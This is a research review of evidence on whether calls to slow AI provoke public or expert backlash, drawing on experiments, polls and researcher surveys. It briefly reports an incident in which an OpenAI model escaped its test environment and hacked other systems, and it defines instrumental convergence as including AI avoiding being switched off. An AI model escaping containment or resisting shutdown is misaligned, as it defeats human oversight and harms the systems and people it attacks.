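People who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had backfired, readers would have become less convinced. The only result that favours the critics is a drop of 0.42 in how serious present harms seemed. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so chance alone would produce a few results like this.

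Hoes and Gilardi's participants still thought present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. But the headlines looked like ordinary news, and Hoes and Gilardi did not ask what participants thought of the people giving the warnings. The headlines could have made readers more worried about AI and also more convinced that the people warning about it are cranks.

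Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and among 718 readers of neutral articles it made little or no difference. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. They came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was too weak to show or rule out a change in their views on whether humans might lose control of AI.

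Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, but they compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the other groups. The result on society is stronger because people answered the same question before and after. The questions about testing were worded differently the second time, which may explain some of the change in those answers. If the change is real, it is awkward for campaigners who want mandatory tests, because a reader who decides that tests don't work may start to favour a halt or may give up on regulation.

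People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

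This method can't detect a backlash because people have to rank the messages, so one theme comes last even if every message persuades them. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. The ranking is useful evidence of what moves people to act, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages made anyone less worried.

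Part of their explanation was terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. But in *Many Labs 4* (2022), 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and failed to find the effect, though some of its proponents disputed the analysis. The messages about jobs and children may instead have done better because those subjects are closer to people's everyday concerns.

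### Who gives the warning

In the summer of 2026 the American research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

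Before the second round, news came out about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. A danger that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed real to them.

This was not a randomised comparison, and Engagious didn't report how many people took part. The second script also included an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not worked, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. So nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Still, an event could plausibly persuade people who distrust the executives, since they don't have to take anyone's word for the danger.

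Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and an emergency off switch, but no pause. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men in a focus group raised the selection worry, that China would not restrain itself if America did, and this led most of them to favour a binding international agreement.

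### An evening at Harvard

Experiments seldom present the full argument for extinction risk from AI, because it takes too long. In March 2026 an audience at Harvard University heard it from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked theirs.

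Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees at the start and end of the evening. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The change depended a good deal on how much respondents already knew.

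| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The drop among experts comes from two of the ten. It is too small to show that experts find the argument weak, though none went up.

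The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people running the survey. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they were the least impressed, the reported average rise is too high. Even so, a very blunt version of the warning did not put off newcomers who were willing to listen, though people who would never attend such a talk may react quite differently.

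### Does alarm make people disbelieve?

The experiment most often cited as evidence that alarm backfires is about climate change. In "Apocalypse Soon?" (2011), the social psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, an article on global warming. Every version began with the same facts, but some ended with devastation and others with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, those who read the bleak ending became more sceptical about warming. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a disaster striking innocent people contradicts this belief, and that some people protect the belief by denying the disaster.

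In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested either that the world is just or that it isn't, and then watched frightening videos about warming. Those given the just-world sentences ended up more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions. This supports the explanation, but because everyone saw the same videos, it can't show how the videos affected belief overall. The first experiment did vary how alarming the message was, but its result depends on a subgroup of 97 students, a small sample on which to base a general rule about warnings.

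Much larger collections of evidence point the other way. In "Appealing to Fear" (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. However, most of the messages were about health, and they worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves. Readers who fear superintelligence have no protective step comparable to quitting smoking.

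The largest test on climate change was by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), who compared eleven short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 per cent. Other interventions worked best for belief and policy support, but raised them by only 2.3 and 2.6 per cent respectively. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less. The effects were small and mostly confined to people who weren't already climate sceptics.

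The most effective intervention for policy support in that study was writing a letter to someone in a future generation. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which American parents instead read letters that an AI had written in the voice of people living in 2050. The parents felt more empathy with those people, but there was no detectable change in their support for climate policy or their donations.

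Alarming messages, then, seem to spread well and stir feelings without changing much else. An AI campaigner whose warning reaches millions may have gained very little support, but that is not a backlash. Feinberg and Willer's result could still hold for some audiences, even if the average effect doesn't show it. A warning that slightly worries most people but makes a hostile minority more opposed would look like a modest success in a survey, but it could do real harm if that minority includes decision-makers.

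### Disliking protesters and supporting their cause

Experiments on protest more clearly separate reactions to the messenger from reactions to the message. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People who learned that protesters had used extreme methods, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, supported the movement less than people who learned of milder protests. In five of the experiments, they also supported the cause less, largely regardless of their politics. They judged the extreme protesters immoral, felt less in common with them and withdrew their support.

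Later experiments on climate protest also found that radical tactics made people dislike the protesters, but did not find the same damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. In both experiments, the blockade lowered support for the group responsible. In the second, which asked more detailed questions, the blockade also raised concern about climate change and people's intention to act.

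Nylund suggested that climate change is now so widely recognised that people can dislike a protester without doubting the problem. If he is right, dislike of protesters is more likely to make people doubt the risk from AI, because few have a settled view of it and many will first hear of it from whoever is loudest. But AI campaigners may meet less partisan rejection than climate campaigners do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans' perceptions of AI were less polarised than those of climate science, and the lead researcher, Dror Walter, said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

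Invented newspaper stories may also be unrepresentative of real coverage. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt describes an experiment that used 100 real British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, weighted towards those with more readers. In the experiment, 2,573 people each read one article and 649 read none. Support for three environmental policies was 3 per cent higher among those who read an article, against a baseline of 47 per cent. The share who called themselves environmentalists was 5 per cent lower, against a baseline of 54 per cent. Concern about climate change didn't measurably change.

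These results are preliminary and the effects are weak, but they fit the idea that people can move away from activists while moving slightly towards what the activists want. Vandeweerdt thinks some readers may have rejected the label because they thought "I'm not like these environmentalists", which is different from ceasing to care about the environment.

People are also poor judges of their own reactions. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 per cent of respondents said disruptive tactics reduced their support for action on climate change, and only 13 per cent said the tactics increased it. Yet reminding a random group of respondents about the protests did not change their beliefs. Someone who tells a pollster that AI protesters put them off the subject may only be expressing irritation.

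A real backlash can still fade. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, found in experiments that disruptive animal rights protests can worsen attitudes in the short term, including willingness to help animals. But *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* cautions against assuming that such effects last, because the group's research on a real protest suggested that they don't. That research, *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, followed public opinion for six months after activists disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023. Favorable responses to AI warnings may also fade, since nearly all the evidence for them comes from questions that people answered within minutes of reading the warnings.

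### When radicals help moderates

Many AI safety researchers ask for testing, reporting and oversight, and some fear that louder calls for a ban will discredit them too. This would be a negative radical flank effect. Experiments have mostly found the opposite effect, though under conditions that may not hold for AI.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. When one group in a movement used radical tactics, participants supported a moderate group in the same movement more. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but participants saw it as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The researchers also varied how radical the first group's agenda was, and a radical agenda did not produce this effect.

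That distinction matters for AI, because most calls to slow it come as open letters, books and lawful demonstrations. These are ordinary tactics, even when the demand is extreme, such as a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If Simpson and colleagues' finding applies to AI, a polite demand for a ban won't make advocates of testing seem more reasonable. By the same reasoning, experiments on blocked roads are weak evidence that a polite demand will reduce support for those advocates.

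*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with different results. In a British experiment with 485 people, about a protest over a university's sustainable catering, the moderates gained support when another group turned violent. In an American experiment with 455 people, about opposition to fracking, support for the moderates did not rise significantly, and the violent group lost support. People who already sympathised with the anti-fracking cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. Here too, the radicals differed from the moderates in their methods, not their aims.

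Social Change Lab looked for the effect around a real protest in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The pollster YouGov questioned 1,741 people beforehand and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to show larger increases in identification with and support for Friends of the Earth, though the links were small (regression coefficients of 0.14 and 0.09 respectively).

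The survey did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil may simply have been following the news more closely. Support for climate policies rose generally, which Social Change Lab attributed mainly to coverage of COP27, a United Nations climate conference under way at the time. Support did not rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything it rose less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. There was also a faint sign of polarisation, with people cool towards Friends of the Earth becoming less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about the protesters. After an earlier round of protests, Social Change Lab had found no loss of support for climate policies across three national polls.

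In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, reported in *They're going too far*, a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The benefit disappeared when the moderates endorsed those actions. Participants saw the moderates who kept their distance as less radical and identified with them more.

An AI researcher who wants testing but not a pause could therefore gain by saying so. But this might hurt the cause of slowing AI, since each researcher who disowns a pause gives its opponents someone to quote. The Austrian experiment measured support for the moderate group, so it doesn't show whether the movement as a whole would benefit. Social Change Lab thought that radicals might help moderates most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the two apart. AI safety is much smaller than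 the climate movement, and many people could not name one organisation in it, let alone distinguish its moderates from its radicals.

### Officials and engineers

Nearly all of these participants were ordinary members of the public, but many of the people who decide what happens to AI are not. A politician who reads a warning also has to consider party leaders, donors, voters and the next election. If voters agree with the warning but rank AI far below the cost of living, a legislator can safely ignore their view. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argued that elites and institutions largely determine the outcome on issues that matter little to the public.

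Politicians may also reason differently from other people. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that they were more likely than other citizens to stick to a policy presented as the status quo. A halt to AI development would be a large departure from the status quo, so it may face more resistance in a parliament than in an online survey. And because only a few officials decide, a warning's average effect is a poor guide to whether it works. A warning that slightly persuades most of a legislature has probably failed if it convinces the chair of the key committee that the people behind it are hysterical.

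Engineers are different again because they already know a lot about AI and have a stake in it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that research on catastrophic risk often meets scepticism even among experts. A warning that surprises a newcomer may contain nothing new for an engineer, which would fit the way opinions moved at Harvard. Calls for a slowdown also criticise engineers directly. Somebody filling in a paid survey loses nothing by agreeing that AI companies are reckless, but an engineer at one of those companies would be condemning her own work. Byrnes predicted that AI researchers like her would come to see safety advocates as enemies, and experiments on the public can't test that prediction.

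Researchers could run experiments on officials. Daniel Bergan (2009) randomly chose which New Hampshire state legislators would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace law, and found that the emails substantially affected how they voted. In a similar trial, researchers could send some legislators a request for AI testing and others a request for a pause, then compare how they treat the next safety bill. Engineers would be harder to study, because colleagues discuss such messages and the control group would soon hear of them.

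Neither kind of trial would capture what happens over several years. Officials and engineers deal with the same campaigners repeatedly and remember their earlier warnings. If a campaigner predicts a disaster by a certain date and it doesn't happen, officials and engineers may trust the next warning less, even if its argument is better. Someone who reads five headlines in an online survey has no such history with the campaigners.

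## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

If calls to slow AI discredit AI safety, belief in the danger and support for slowing down should fall after prominent calls, or at least among the people who heard them. Pollsters have surveyed Americans about AI many times since the March 2023 pause letter, so a large drop should be visible. A small drop would be hard to detect because pollsters have rarely asked the same question twice.

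### After the letters of 2023

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent said they did and 13 per cent said they didn't. YouGov didn't mention in the question that anyone disagreed with the letter.

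Later that month the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed and briefly gave the view of others who objected. In *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (2023), it estimated that 51 per cent of Americans supported the pause and 25 per cent opposed it. The wording probably explains much of the difference, though perhaps not all, since YouGov got 60 per cent support with another version that also included an opposing statement.

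Rethink Priorities also asked people in April how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, and repeated the question on 2 and 3 June. Between the two polls, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement signed by many leading researchers and executives, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The June poll reached 2,407 people, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The share who worried at most a little about AI fell from 71 to 68 per cent. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April one, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The warning didn't make people less worried, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down, so the polls don't test how people react to a slowdown call.

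Polls may miss a backlash if people are too embarrassed to say what they think. To check for this, the April poll asked respondents what share of other Americans believed that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, since people who hide an unpopular opinion may still attribute it to others. Nine per cent said they believed this themselves, while the average guess about other people was 18 per cent and the median 13 per cent. Rethink Priorities thought that some respondents might be understating their own fears or overestimating everyone else's.

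Most people had given the subject little thought. Only 4 per cent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent who picked nuclear war, and more people expected AI to do good than harm. Support for a pause was widespread but weakly held, so a determined campaign against a pause could plausibly have reduced that support.

### After the industry's own calls

By September 2026 the people asking for a slowdown included the heads of some frontier labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay on 12 September that the industry should pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Several polls followed within weeks. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing, in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September and was reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing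 enough*. A few days later AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results.

The table lists these alongside the 2023 polls, including one on a legally enforced pause. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned that poll from YouGov, and AI Impacts listed it in a round-up.

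| Poll | Date | Question | In favour of slowing | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Six-month pause, citing its signatories | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Pause, with an opposing view | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | Slowing AI development: good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
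| AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI in the US: developing too quickly or too slowly? | 64% | 8% |

The two polls of April 2023 differ by 18 points, more than any 2023 poll differs from any 2026 poll. A change of a few points in either direction could easily go undetected in these polls, but a collapse in support would be visible, and there is no sign of one. The closest earlier match to the AP-NORC question is a 2023 survey described in Humanist Perspectives, in which about 49 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. If the two surveys are comparable, that share has grown by about 15 points during three years of calls for a slowdown.

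Reuters and Ipsos have repeated some of their questions, which allows a better comparison. In a poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, that was roughly the same share as in August 2025. The share of adults who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March. With samples of this size, though, a three-point rise could be due to chance.

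In the September poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The published results don't give their views separately, but limits can be worked out. Even if all of the other 31 per cent favoured slowing AI and everyone opposed to it had followed the news, about 35 per cent of those who followed the news would favour a slowdown and at most 19 per cent would oppose it. So the people who heard the calls did not mostly turn against them, although some may have become less favourable than before.

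Calls to slow AI are also easier to accept when they come from AI companies, because the head of a company that builds AI is hard to dismiss as a Luddite. People who tolerate his call might react differently to the same call from a campaigner.

### Slower, but ahead of China

In a CBS News poll of 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down.

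These preferences conflict if only America slows down. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But respondents didn't have to say how far behind they would be willing to fall. Many may have assumed that a careful America would stay in the lead, and the selection worry is that it might not. A mutual slowdown would give the public more of what it wants than a unilateral one, but none of these polls asked people to choose between the two.

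### Has the issue become partisan?

In April 2023 support for a pause did not vary detectably with party, although Democrats favoured a federal AI regulator more than Republicans did. By September 2026 the parties differed on pace, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying in the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too quickly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of voters that ended in October, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Limits on building data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, were supported by 69 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans.

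Democrats are more worried about AI, but most Republicans also think it is moving too fast and want tighter rules. CBS News reported that views on AI did not closely follow party. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. The parties differed more on other issues. The environment mattered more to Democrats, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that economic growth and competition with China mattered more to Republicans. Neither party was clearly more trusted to handle AI. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

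The party gap may have opened mainly because Democrats grew more worried about AI. About half of each party supported a pause in 2023, and 54 per cent of Republicans now think AI is moving too fast. This explanation is a guess, since the two polls asked different questions. The gap would be a sign of backlash if it had opened because Republicans heard the calls to slow AI and turned against them. President Trump has opposed slowing AI on the ground that China would gain an advantage, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But a third of Republican voters told Reuters and Ipsos that his administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all.

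Differences by age may have changed more than differences by party. The oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause in April 2023, and that June people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement on extinction. In September 2026, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60. Calls for a slowdown are unlikely to have caused this reversal. Job worries are a more plausible explanation, since people in their twenties are just starting their careers.

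### What else moved opinion

Calls to slow AI were only part of the AI news in 2026. The Hugging Face hack became public over the summer. In early September a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Data centres were raising electricity bills and annoying their neighbours, and candidates from both parties were promising to pause construction. In the October poll 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 60 per cent said the same of illegal immigration. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

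Someone like Theusch may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having heard an argument about extinction. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. So support for a slowdown can grow without the people who first called for one gaining credibility.

The same events could also have masked a backlash. If the September calls had reduced concern about AI by five points, while the hacking, the resignation and the fear of unemployment had increased it by eight, polls would have shown a rise of three points, which is what Reuters and Ipsos found between August and September. The share of people who think AI could get out of control stayed at 62 per cent, perhaps because little changed people's minds, or perhaps because large effects cancelled out.

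A pollster could better estimate how a call to slow AI affects opinion by interviewing the same people before and after it and asking what they had heard. This would not settle the question, because people who follow AI news differ in other ways from people who don't. Avoiding this problem requires randomly assigning who hears the call.

The polls are therefore good evidence against a large backlash among the American public, but they could easily miss a small one. They also leave out most AI researchers, who Byrnes predicted would be hostile.

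### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times, including in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, before and after the 2023 letters. In 2022, 69 per cent of 738 researchers said society should give AI safety research more priority than it did, up from 49 per cent in 2016. In 2023, 70 per cent of 2,778 researchers said so. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. If the letters had made researchers dismiss the subject, these numbers should have fallen. However, ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and the second drew on more conferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the letters.

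Researchers were much more divided than the public about slowing down. The 2023 survey asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, including about 5 per cent who chose a much slower one, while 27 per cent chose the current rate and 38 per cent a faster one. The question told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to worry that a slowdown would hold back only the more cautious developers. Most still did not want one. Calls for a slowdown therefore divide researchers, whereas most of them already want more safety work.

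AI Impacts published another edition of its survey in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024, so the results can't show how researchers reacted to calls made in 2025 or 2026 to slow AI.

To study why researchers doubt the danger, Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on this statement, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

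Yet 77 per cent also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. People can evidently think a risk is exaggerated and still think somebody should work on it. Only 17 per cent said safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry were the least likely to say so. The profession doesn't seem to regard safety researchers as enemies, though Field didn't ask what respondents thought of people who want AI development to stop.

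Many respondents in Field's survey knew little about the arguments. Only 21 per cent said they knew well or fairly well what "instrumental convergence" means, which is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

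The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. They knew the terms and feared the risks, so their answers alone may have produced part of the correlation.

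Field also gave each participant one of four texts, chosen at random, and asked about their beliefs before and after they read it. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and another was Bill Joy's essay on relinquishment. The third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift wasn't statistically significant, and the vivid account changed opinions about as much as the magazine article did. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing.

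Only 87 people continued past the reading, or roughly 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. If some of the 24 who dropped out did so because the text annoyed them, the survey would also have missed the people most likely to show a backlash. The written comments suggest what irritates experts. One respondent complained of a lack of evidence and "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it.

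## How critics have answered calls to slow AI, 2015 to 2026

Officials, executives and leading AI researchers rarely appear in polls, but many of them respond publicly to calls to slow AI. Since 2015 they have raised four main objections: that the advocates of a slowdown are alarmists who dislike technology, that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, that the advocates want to hold back competitors or advertise their own products, and that a slowdown is unworkable because rivals will carry on. An angry reply is poor evidence of a backlash if the critic held the same view before the call.

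### The Luddite Award

In July 2015 more than 1,000 scientists and technologists signed an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute organised it. Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and researchers at Google and Facebook signed.

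Six months later, Musk and Hawking won a Luddite Award from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that had asked the public to vote for the year's worst anti-technology idea. "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" came first of ten nominees, with 27 per cent of the vote (ITIF, 2016).

The award was for describing a danger, not for asking anyone to stop work, although it looks like a punishment for the letter. The list of nominees that ITIF (2015) published that December had a separate entry for the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and that entry didn't win. The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* linked the award to warnings about both AI and "killer robots". If critics use the word "Luddite" just as freely for people who only describe the danger, safety researchers gain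 little protection from it by keeping quiet about a slowdown.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites themselves but gave "aid and comfort" to people who were. He complained that science-fiction scenarios would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less AI research. He told CNET, in a remark ITIF reproduced, that it was reasonable to ask for safe development, but that "their tone scares people". So he mostly objected to how Musk and Hawking spoke. His forecast about support for research was wrong, as investment in AI has grown enormously since 2016 despite whatever fear they caused.

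The Luddite label may have hurt ITIF more than its targets. VentureBeat's *Tech policy group brands Elon Musk a Luddite* mocked applying it to a man who ran electric car and rocket companies. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb" and noted that the previous year's main winners were American states that had stopped Musk's own company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers.

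### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, called the proposal a terrible idea. His main objection was that a pause would not work, because he thought nobody could stop every team from building larger models unless governments stepped in. He also thought governments would harm competition and innovation if they halted technologies they didn't understand. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked about fear of new technology, comparing the letter to an imaginary demand by the Catholic Church in 1440 for a six-month halt to printing. In a public discussion with Ng that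 April, LeCun said he was willing to regulate products but not research. Other critics suspected Musk's motives because he had signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company.

Many signatories would have agreed with Ng. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

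They had signed to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down because of it, though he admitted that nobody could know. The paper covers only people who chose to reply and has not been peer reviewed, but it shows that the letter's opponents often attacked a belief its signatories didn't hold.

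The gap between what an open letter requests and what its signatories believe is also a problem for the signatories. A letter can attract more support if people treat it as a general expression of concern, but officials may then discount its specific request. A legislator who hears that many signatories neither expected a pause nor thought it was the best step has less reason to take the next letter literally.

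### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's harms

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The paper's lead authors, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, disagreed publicly with the letter, writing that it focused on imaginary future systems and ignored worker exploitation, data taken without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. They rejected the case for the pause but still wanted regulation that would make companies open about their systems and accountable for them.

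That June the editors of *Nature* made a similar objection, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He used commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, 5 per cent, is 500,000 times that limit.

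This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how legislators should divide their time between present and future harms, or that slowing AI is the best response. Price recommended working on both kinds of harm together.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction is supposed to distract people from present harms by doing four things: increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate while asking to regulate themselves, letting companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write proposals about AI that doesn't exist yet.

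They accepted that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that warnings had caused this, and thought ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. They also noted that money spent on AI could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They agreed that executives were prominent in the debate, but many people from universities and civil society who had no product to sell also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

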